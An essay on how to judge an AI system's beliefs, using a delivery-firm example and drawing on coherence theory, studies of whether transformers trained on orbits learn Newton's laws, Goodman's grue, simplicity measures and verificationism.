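A better measure of coherence would not solve the problem. Philosophers proved this in the early 2000s. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann asked whether any measure could guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. They imagined independent sources that each report one claim. Let *x* be how often a source reports a claim that is false, relative to how often it reports one that is true. A perfect source has an *x* of 0 and a useless one has an *x* of 1. If *a₀* is the initial probability that none of three claims is false, *a₁* that exactly one is, and so on, then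 after all three reports

*P*(all three true) = *a₀* / (*a₀* + *a₁x* + *a₂x²* + *a₃x³*).

Consider two sets of three claims, each with a 10% chance of being entirely true before anyone reports them:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after weak reports (*x* = 0.5) | All true after strong reports (*x* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
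| Set B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Set A is more likely to be true if the sources are weak, and Set B if they are strong. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to each other, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some sets can't be ranked by coherence.

Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses who may be fully reliable or guessing, when nobody knows which. He also emphasised that agreement is worth nothing unless each source is at least slightly credible by itself and the sources are independent.

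Suppose the firm gives a bridge closure a probability of 0.1. A driver then reports that the bridge is closed, and this driver is five times as likely to report a closure when there is one as when there isn't. The probability rises to 0.36. If a second, equally reliable driver independently reports the closure, it rises to 0.74, but if the second driver is only repeating the first, it stays at 0.36.

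Independence is especially doubtful for a language model's beliefs. Thousands of web pages may have copied one mistake from the same encyclopedia article, and the model may then have learnt many other claims that agree with that mistake. The number of beliefs that support each other is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence there is. Coherence can still be useful, because the proofs only rule out a measure that works in every case, and agreement between sources known to be independent is still good evidence.

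### Which errors coherence can find

A coherence check can find an error only if the error conflicts with something else the system holds. When the tunnel opened beside the bridge, for example, someone may have corrected the belief that a closure stops the route but left the rule that sends the vaccine truck on a £500 detour. The two now conflict, so a check can find the mistake. If nobody had corrected either, they would still agree, and comparing them would not reveal that both were out of date.

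The same applies to numbers. Suppose the system gives rain a probability of 0.25, lateness on rainy days 0.8, lateness on dry days 0.2, and lateness overall 0.5. The first three imply an overall figure of 0.35, so at least one of the four is wrong. The check can't identify which, but the firm's records show that the truck was late on 35% of days, so the 0.5 is wrong. If the system had instead given lateness a probability of 0.5 on both rainy and dry days, its numbers would have been coherent and the check would have missed the error.

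Coherence checks are good at catching slips in arithmetic, answers that change with the wording of a question, and corrections that haven't been applied to related beliefs. They can also flag an isolated mistake among many well-supported beliefs. They miss errors that a whole group of beliefs shares, and false beliefs with no connection to anything else. They are unreliable when most of the connected beliefs are wrong, because the one that doesn't fit may be the true one. The simulations by Trpin and Justin showed that automatically rejecting whatever lowers coherence can preserve early mistakes.

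The delivery firm should use conflicts to decide what to investigate, and shouldn't retire a belief just because more of the other beliefs conflict with it than support it. When it finds a conflict, the firm can look up the evidence for each belief, find a situation in which the beliefs predict different outcomes, and test which one occurs. If the evidence can't yet settle the conflict, the firm can temporarily adjust the probabilities to make them coherent, save the original numbers, and record that the conflict is unresolved.

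## When accurate predictions come from a wrong picture of the world

The delivery firm's system could pass every held-out test, hold consistent beliefs, and still be wrong about why the trucks run late. Astronomy has an example of two accounts that predict equally well. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on moons, comets and falling apples. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next year, but only Newton's helps in planning a rocket flight.

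### Training a network on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

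The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that weren't in its training data. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet would stay still.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. Newton's law is

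*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. The task itself was feasible, because a very simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

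Three language models from 2025 also did badly at filling in the forces along an orbit after being given 10 of 450 values. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so this was a weaker test of the models' knowledge of physics.

### How the inductive bias probe works

One failed task could be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test. When data are limited, every learning system tends to fill the gaps in a particular way, a tendency called its *inductive bias*. The test, an *inductive bias probe*, checks whether a network fills gaps as if it knew the true state of the world.

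MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives Vafa's picture of the simplest case, a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. Suppose the frog starts on the first pad. After "right" it is on the second pad, and after "right, right, left" it is there too. A network that keeps track of the frog should treat these two sequences alike in any new task that depends only on the pad. The probe has five steps:

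1. Define the state that the network is supposed to have learnt. For the frog it is the pad, and for orbits it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. For the frog, each task labels every pad 0 or 1 at random. For orbits, each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples of each task.
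4. Ask all the copies about the same new sequences.
5. Compare the answers in pairs. Sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer from every copy, and sequences that lead to different states should often get different answers.

Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so the test for orbits compared the network with a method that had the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

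Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on networks trained on the frog's moves and on games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board and flip each other's. The trained networks' top predictions were always legal moves for the frog and were legal more than 99% of the time for Othello. On the probe, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Network | Frog, five pads: same state, same answer | Frog: different states, different answers | Othello: same state, same answer | Othello: different states, different answers |
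|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older design) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer that had seen no games or moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained networks did better with fewer pads. In Othello, the transformer trained on millions of games scored no higher than one trained on none.

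A further experiment suggests why. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right next moves. The transformer was also worse at telling apart boards that allowed the same moves (0.46) than boards that allowed different ones (0.62). It had been trained to name legal moves and could reread the whole game before each one, so it never had to keep a complete board in memory.

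A network with a low score can still have learnt something about the board. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy on a new task, identifying which player has more discs, from 75% to 96%.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to three choices about its inputs and training.

The first was the use of bins. Each bin starts with a random code, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa's team had released had learnt this only roughly. When they converted its codes back into coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network with such imprecise coordinates can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to work out gravity.

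They therefore gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct these errors. With the right amount of noise, the network forecast better than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

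The third choice was how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (*R*², the share of variation explained, was 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less accurately (about 0.9). They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

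Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network with a long record of the planet's past positions can instead fit a curve to the whole path and extend it.

The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A filter that compared the two networks' forecasts would therefore have kept the one with ellipses and discarded the one with forces.

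The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that built-in assumptions can be simple and general, but that without them the correct model "is impossible to learn". The experiments support the first claim better than the second. None of the three assumptions refers to gravity or inverse squares. But the researchers chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. In a field where nobody knows the law, forecasting scores would have favoured the longer record.

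In the commentary *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu recommends more varied training tasks as another way to get a Newtonian model. Fitting ellipses works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both.

### The dispute over the probe

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may destroy the knowledge that the probe is meant to detect. To test this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear readout of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first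 readout's accuracy.

They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Because the masses didn't vary, the network could reduce its errors without using speed or distance, and its record of both weakened. But the unchanged network had not learnt Newton's law exactly either. The readout was typically wrong by about a quarter, and the formula that best matched it contained a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover part.

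Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the original network forecast badly, the readout's correlation with the true energy was 0.21. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to estimate the energy during the test.

The two teams measured different things. Internò and colleagues showed that information about the force was present in the network, and Vafa and colleagues showed that the network didn't rely on it when learning something new. The second result matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune a network for new tasks, provided the fine-tuning data are varied.

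Later work has partly succeeded. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), the internal frequencies of a predictive network matched Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to its period, with an exponent of −1.4991 where the law has −1.5. The law again describes a pattern in the orbits, not the force that produces them.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long record but also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. They also fine-tuned nine versions of the network on 25 force values per orbit and scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The best version averaged 0.54 and the plain network 0.34, though each had only one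 initial training run. Building in some physics helped, but none of the nine versions came close to Newton's law.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Different pictures of the world can agree on everything observed so far. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two programs that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions. The other calculates the orbits of Earth and Mars and works out the direction from one to the other. We can't tell from a good match with the records which program produced the predictions.

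Liu gives the example of Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy. At the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by less than one part in 100 million. At half the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives a value 24% higher. Before anyone could measure fast particles, no experiment on moving objects could have shown that Newton's formula was wrong.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that such rivals always exist. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a cut-off date, say 1 January 2030, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that the emeralds miners dig up in 2030 will be blue.

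The delivery firm could face the same problem in choosing between "rain delays trucks" and "rain delays trucks until the end of 2029, and dry weather delays them after that". The two beliefs give identical forecasts for every day before 2030, so their log scores are equal and Bayes' theorem leaves their relative odds unchanged. Testing them on held-out days doesn't help, because those days also come before 2030. Everyone would reject the second belief, but for reasons that aren't in the delivery records.

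A more realistic rival replaces the date with a condition the tests never included. If the firm has no records from days below −10 °C, it can't tell "rain and snow delay trucks" from "rain and snow delay trucks unless it is colder than −10 °C".

A similar point about learning methods follows from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose the firm wants to forecast whether the truck will be late on each of the next three days. There are eight possible sequences of late and on-time days. If all eight are equally likely whatever happened before, every forecasting method gets an average of 1.5 days right, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the records suggest. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and the method favours those.

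The theorem shows that no method can learn from data alone. Every method also relies on assumptions, which may be visible, like Liu's limit of two positions, or hidden in the design of the network. The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice, because the real world has regularities.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two beliefs fit the data equally well, most people choose the simpler one. One way to make "simpler" exact is to count the bits needed to write everything down. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) illustrates this with astronomy. Tycho Brahe's observations filled a thick book of coordinates. With Kepler's laws, a few numbers for each planet are enough to regenerate its path, and Newton's laws extended the saving to moons and comets. The measure is

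total description length = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* given *M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the model and *L*(*D* given *M*) is the number needed to record the data with the model's help. The second part is the log score with its sign reversed, so better predictions make it shorter.

Suppose the firm's records cover 200 days, with lateness on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. By a standard approximation, encoding each adjustable number in a model takes half of log₂ 200, or about 3.8 bits. The table leaves out the few bits needed to identify the model.

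| Model | Adjustable numbers | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance of lateness for every day | 1 | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Separate chances for rainy and dry days | 2 | 8 | 143 | 151 |
| Separate chances for rainy and dry days on each weekday | 10 | 38 | 137 | 175 |

The third model fits the old records best, but its extra numbers take more bits to describe than the better fit saves. The belief that changes in 2030 also scores worse than plain "rain delays trucks", because it fits equally well but needs extra bits for the date.

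Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994) that simpler models tend to predict better because they overfit less. Their argument uses Akaike's penalty for adjustable numbers and doesn't require nature itself to be simple. One of their examples is Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, each planet had its own adjustable circle that in effect copied the Sun's yearly motion. Copernicus replaced all these circles with a single orbit of the Earth.

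Their argument supports simplicity as a guide to prediction, not to truth. If Fridays make a tiny difference to lateness, a model that ignores them is false, but with only 200 days of data it may still forecast better than a model that estimates the difference. The argument also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. If dry weather started delaying trucks in 2030, that assumption would fail, so Akaike's formula can't rule out such a change.

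Another difficulty, as Goodman's example shows, is that simplicity depends on the language. Suppose some people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen is the reverse of grue. For them, "green" means "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen". They need a date to define green, just as we need one to define grue. Bins had a similar effect on the orbit network, because a smooth path is simple to describe with coordinates but not with 7,000 unrelated labels.

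Switching programming languages can change a description's length by at most the length of a translation program. Enough data will outweigh this difference if one belief predicts better than another. But if two beliefs fit all the data equally well, the difference remains, and the choice of language may decide between them.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words like "green" that people have already used in many successful predictions. For a belief filter, this means describing beliefs in terms that have worked elsewhere, such as rainfall and temperature, and choosing those terms before the test. The rule is sensible, but it too relies on past success.

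### Does a wrong picture matter?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On this view, a physicist can use the theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, explain that van Fraassen allows science to have further aims, but truth about the unobservable is not one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes the view as highly influential, though few philosophers have adopted it.

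Van Fraassen's standard is harder to meet than it may sound, because it covers everything observable, not just what people have observed so far. He would not object to an orbit network merely because it contained no forces. But if someone used its picture of gravity to predict the tides or a spacecraft's path and got them wrong, that picture would fail his test too. The belief about dry weather would also fail it in 2030.

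Scientific realists think a theory's predictive success is also evidence for its claims about unobservable things. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in an Oxford Philosophical Society essay, 2026). The philosopher John Worrall asks how theories about electrons could predict so accurately what happens in particle accelerators if nothing like electrons exists.

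In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied with a list of theories that were successful in their time but that scientists now consider false, including those of phlogiston, the aether, caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the four humours of medicine. Laudan also argued that theories about real things can fail. Lu notes in *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* that early chemical theories of atoms were unsuccessful, though atoms exist.

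Realists have two main answers. One is that Laudan picked the examples, so the list doesn't show how often successful theories turn out to be false. The other is that a false theory's success came from parts of it that were at least approximately true. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) examines this second answer. In 1818, for example, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a round object's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle, and an experiment found it. Fresnel believed that the waves travelled through the aether, but the prediction depended only on how waves combine.

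The true parts of a theory are easy to pick out in hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* therefore asks whether some parts are more likely than others to survive. A belief filter can at least identify in advance which parts the predictions depend on, by removing each one and measuring how much accuracy is lost. Removing the aether from Fresnel's theory of light, for example, would not have changed its prediction of a bright spot. A part that passes this test can still be false, since some calculations about heat relied on caloric, a fluid that doesn't exist.

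Laudan's list is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof, and Putnam's argument is strongest when a belief predicts something that nobody built it to fit. Realists and constructive empiricists would both tell the firm to test the belief on observable cases unlike those it has already passed, so the firm can act without choosing between the two views. They disagree only about what to conclude if the belief keeps passing.

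### New tasks

A judge can start by checking whether the system's knowledge carries over to a different job. If the delivery system understands how rain slows traffic, it should need only a few examples to forecast fuel use on wet days or lateness on another route. The judge should compare it with an untrained copy given the same examples, and use examples from varied conditions, to avoid the problem Internò and colleagues found. A readout of the unchanged system would also show whether it has information it doesn't use.

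If the system proposes a law, the judge should grade the law separately from how well it fits the data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat the reference fit to the atmospheric carbon dioxide record but recovered only the trend in the law the researchers had hidden. On a problem about how liquids absorb light, all 14 models recovered the published formula, but none found the whole hidden law.

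### Interventions

Two pictures of the world that make the same predictions about undisturbed events can make different predictions about an intervention, which changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's laws imply that a planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed, so it would leave and never return. A network that predicts orbits by fitting an ellipse to past positions would predict another lap of the old circle.

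A judge can do this in a simulator, and the firm can do something similar in town by washing the road on a dry morning. If the trucks then run late, the cause is the water on the road, not the falling rain.

Actions have to vary enough for a system to identify their effects. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) links how well a system can do this to how much the least varied action varies. If the firm always sends trucks early when it rains, it can't use its records to separate the effect of rain from the effect of an early start, so it should choose the departure time at random on some rainy days.

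Even an agent that chooses its own experiments can miss something basic. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world. It worked out how gravity weakened with distance but missed a constant push to the north. Watching one object far from the others would have revealed the push.

Judges can also intervene on the system itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that control simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. They had each agent's world model forecast the agent's internal state many steps ahead, then compared the forecast with the state the agent formed after seeing what happened. Some agents that worked from camera images did their tasks well even though the forecasts were poor. When the researchers removed the other parts of one such agent and planned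 with its world model alone, its performance collapsed on two of the three tasks, so its success on those two had depended on the parts they removed.

Editing a network's internal activity can show both whether it uses a belief and which method it uses to calculate. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which researchers required two kinds of correlational evidence and two kinds of causal evidence before concluding that a transformer used a particular method to predict oscillations.

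### Shifted conditions

The last kind of test keeps the task the same but changes the circumstances. Christou and colleagues found that the network that did best on ordinary orbits had a built-in module for comparing the positions and motions of pairs of bodies. A different network, which had learnt to predict how its own internal state for each body would change, did best on very elongated orbits and in much longer forecasts. Someone who tested the networks only on ordinary orbits would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the harder conditions.

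*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations that report a single average, because the average can hide the conditions in which a model fails. The delivery firm should give separate scores for snow, night deliveries and new routes, and list the conditions it has never tested. Until it has records from days below −10 °C, it should treat the system's forecasts for such days as guesses.

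## Beliefs that no available test can reach

The delivery firm will get records from days below −10 °C if it waits for a cold enough winter, but other beliefs will stay untested however long it waits. A filter that retired every belief without a successful prediction would discard some beliefs that the firm depends on and some that are almost certainly true.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why the filter has trouble |
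|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 13 is a prime number | Not a predictive kind of claim: proof settles it |
| Definitions | "Late" means more than 15 minutes after the promised time | Not a predictive kind of claim: people choose it |
| Moral claims | The firm should not make exhausted drivers work | Not a predictive kind of claim, or at least no agreed prediction follows |
| Counterfactuals | Tuesday's late truck would have been on time if it had left an hour earlier | No prediction follows about that truck |
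| Events beyond observation | A galaxy goes on existing once it is too far away for its light ever to reach Earth | No prediction follows |
| One-off events | The town will vote to merge with its neighbour | A prediction follows, but one result is weak evidence |
| Long-run consequences | The new tunnel will leave the town better off in 200 years | A prediction follows, but nobody can check it in time |

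A claim in this table can later become testable. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon, which no rocket could then reach. Ayer counted the claim as testable in principle, because he knew which observations would settle it. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, so a filter that deleted the belief in 1936 for lack of a test would have done so 23 years before those photographs.

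Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual. Suppose the firm chooses departure times at random on rainy days. Trucks that leave at the normal time are late on 80% of those days, and trucks that leave early are late on 30%. Early starts help on average, but the chance that an early start would have saved a particular late truck could be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%. If early starts never make a truck late, they prevent 50 of the 80 late arrivals in every 100 trips. If they delay all 20 trucks that would otherwise be on time, they must prevent 70 of the 80. Both accounts predict the same results in every such experiment, because no truck can leave at two times on one morning.

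A one-off event gives the firm only one result. If one belief gives a yes vote on the merger a probability of 0.9 and a rival gives it 0.6, a yes vote shifts the odds in favor of the first by a factor of only 1.5. Even if the 0.9 is right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 13 similar votes on average. The firm can pool many unrelated forecasts made by the same method, but that tests the method more than the belief about this town.

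### Does every belief need to make a prediction?

Critics of Yudkowsky's rule that beliefs should constrain what one expects often object that many good beliefs don't. Neither "We should save more lives rather than fewer" nor the rule itself implies anything about what anyone will see. They add that we can reject bad beliefs without the rule. We can reject the professor's label for Wilkinsen because its definition is circular, and phlogiston because chemists now have a better explanation of fire.

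The usual reply is that the rule covers only factual claims. This exempts moral claims, definitions and the rule itself, which is advice about how to think. The claims about the distant galaxy and Tuesday's truck remain a problem, because they are about what exists or what would have happened, yet they predict nothing. Mathematics is also a difficult case, since "13 is prime" seems to be a fact, but nobody checks it by looking at the world.

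The reply also gives people an easy way to protect a favourite belief. When "Fridays are unlucky" fails its test, a driver could say that it was never meant as a factual claim. The firm can then check how the system uses the belief. If the belief raises the forecast of lateness on Fridays, it makes predictions and has to pass the test, whatever anyone calls it. Claims that mix facts and values need to be split. In "Exhausted drivers shouldn't work, because they crash more", the firm can test the claim about crashes but not the claim about what matters.

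### Why the verification principle failed

The logical positivists, a movement that began among philosophers in Vienna in the 1920s, tried to turn a similar rule into a theory of meaning. Under their *verification principle*, a sentence that is not true or false by the meaning of its words alone is meaningful only if observation can count for or against it. They wanted to exclude metaphysics, such as claims about "the Absolute", while keeping all of science. Ayer presented the idea to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011) reviews the attempts to make the principle exact, using "the Absolute is lazy" as its example of nonsense.

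| To be meaningful, a sentence must be one that... | Problem |
|---|---|
| observations could prove | Excludes "arsenic is poisonous", because nobody can observe every dose |
| observations could disprove | Excludes "there is at least one red swan", because the search never ends |
| observations could prove or disprove | Excludes "every question has an answer", because nobody can check all questions, or rule out all answers to one |
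| implies some observation when combined with other premises that don't imply it alone | Excludes nothing |

The last version, Ayer's own, allows claims about electrons, which nobody observes directly, because those claims imply observations when combined with other premises. But Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any sentence can pass this test, since it puts no limit on the other premises. For example, "the Absolute is lazy", combined with "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", implies the observation "this is red".

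In his second edition, in 1946, Ayer therefore required the helping premises to be testable themselves or true by definition. The logician Alonzo Church found a way around this requirement. His method works with a sentence such as "Either the gauge is dry and the traffic light is red, or the bridge is open and the Absolute is not lazy." If the gauge is wet, this sentence implies that the bridge is open, which is observable, so it qualifies as a helping premise. Adding "the Absolute is lazy" to it rules out the second half, so the light must be red. "The Absolute is lazy" therefore helps to imply an observation and counts as meaningful.

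Carl Hempel gave a simpler example. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes the test because it implies "this is red". If the whole sentence is meaningful, it is hard to deny that "the Absolute is lazy" is meaningful too.

Critics also applied the principle to itself. It doesn't seem to be true by definition, and no observation could confirm it, so by its own standard it is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* explains that Rudolf Carnap answered by treating the principle as a proposal about what language empiricists should use. Others in the group leaned towards conditional advice: if you want your reasoning to respond to evidence, avoid statements that experience can't support or undermine, even indirectly. Both answers avoid the contradiction, but neither proves that metaphysics is meaningless.

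### Which problems carry over to a filter

The firm can filter an AI's beliefs without claiming that untested ones are meaningless, so it loses nothing by accepting Carnap's answer. It can test part of its policy by checking whether filtered systems forecast better than unfiltered ones, but no test could show that accurate forecasts are worth having.

Universal laws cause less trouble when beliefs have probabilities, since each success can raise a law's probability without proving it. Still, suppose a system uses the coin formula from earlier and has seen 1,000 successes in a row. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to success in the next case, but only 0.001 to success in all of the next million. To become confident in an exact law, the system has to start with some probability that the law always holds, and that starting figure can't come from the data.

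Hempel's conjunction carries over in a weakened form. Suppose the firm joins "trucks are late on 80% of rainy days" to "the Absolute is lazy", and gives each a probability of 0.5. The ten rainy days described earlier raised the rain belief to 0.87 against its rival. They also raise the combined claim, from 0.25 to 0.44, although the Absolute stays at 0.5. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved that an irrelevant addition always gets this free ride. They also proved that the combined claim gains less than the original on two of three common measures of support:

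| Measure of support | Rain belief alone | Rain belief plus the Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| New probability minus old | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if false | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| New probability divided by old | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A filter can avoid the problem by splitting combined claims and measuring how much each part adds to predictive accuracy. Removing the claim about the Absolute changes no forecast, so that claim adds nothing.

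Berlin's trick is harder to stop. A system might hold "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, rain delays trucks" instead of holding "rain delays trucks" directly. Unless the system can relearn the effect of rain without them, removing either belief worsens its forecasts by 0.21 bits a day, so both look valuable. The firm therefore has to try replacing beliefs as well as removing them. Here "rain delays trucks" gives the same forecasts in fewer words, so the firm can drop both beliefs about the Absolute.

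The same replacement wouldn't work well for electrons. Logicians have shown that any theory can be rewritten to mention only observable things, but the result may be an endless list with no apparent pattern. A few claims about electrons cover chemistry, lightning and computer chips, and nobody has a short substitute that leaves electrons out. After Ayer's definitions failed, Hempel concluded that observation tests whole theories, and that theories differ in how closely they connect to experience.

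### Mathematics earns its place through physics

W. V. Quine defended mathematics using his view that beliefs are tested together rather than one at a time. No experiment tests numbers by themselves, but physics needs them. Quantum mechanics, for example, describes the state of an atom with a mathematical object called a Hilbert space, and it is hard to see how anyone could state the theory without one. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories can't do without, including mathematical objects. On this view, a successful prediction about an atom supports the mathematics as well as the physics.

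The argument supports only the mathematics that science uses. Quine dismissed the highest reaches of set theory as "mathematical recreation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. The entry also covers three objections:

- Hartry Field rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. Field argues that mathematics shortens calculations and doesn't have to be true to do so.
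- Penelope Maddy points out that scientists happily rely on assumptions they know to be false. For example, they treat the sea as infinitely deep when they analyse waves.
- Elliott Sober notes that evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Newton's and Einstein's theories use the same arithmetic, so an observation that favours Einstein does nothing for arithmetic.

Sober's objection is the most important for a filter, because it means that arithmetic has no alternative to be compared with. If the firm removed arithmetic to measure its value, it couldn't calculate the score. But the firm only needs to know whether the mathematics is correct, not whether numbers exist, and a proof is better evidence of correctness than a record of successes. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting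 repeated factors. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, so a filter that relied on successful predictions would have become almost certain of a false claim.

Quine's defence also supports the belief that the galaxy still exists, because this follows from physical laws that have passed many tests. A theory in which galaxies vanish once they are out of reach needs an extra rule that explains nothing. Similarly, what the firm knows about traffic supports a claim about Tuesday's truck, though only within the limits that the experiment left open.

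### Why this works badly for ethics

If the firm removes "exhausted drivers shouldn't work" from its system, the forecasts of lateness stay the same. No successful theory of traffic needs moral truths in the way that physics needs numbers. Quine complained of the "methodological infirmity of ethics" because scientists can check a prediction against events that don't depend on their theory, while people can judge an act only by moral standards they already hold. Ayer had gone further and treated moral statements as expressions of emotion, which are neither true nor false.

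Quine's colleague Morton White thought that feelings could serve as observations in testing moral beliefs. Suppose a moral principle and a description of an act together imply that the act was wrong, but the person who did it doesn't feel that it was wrong. White argued that the person may revise the principle or the description, much as a chemist revises a theory when litmus paper turns an unexpected colour. Quine replied that everyone who sees rain will agree to "it's raining", whereas agreement to "that's outrageous" often depends on background beliefs that witnesses don't share. White answered that this is a difference of degree, since a physicist's report from an instrument also depends on specialist knowledge. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, sides partly with White and holds that experience can test some moral claims, though not through feelings of obligation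 in the way White proposed.

The difference of degree is large for a filter. A system could learn to predict very accurately which acts people will call outrageous, but its accuracy would not show whether those people are right.

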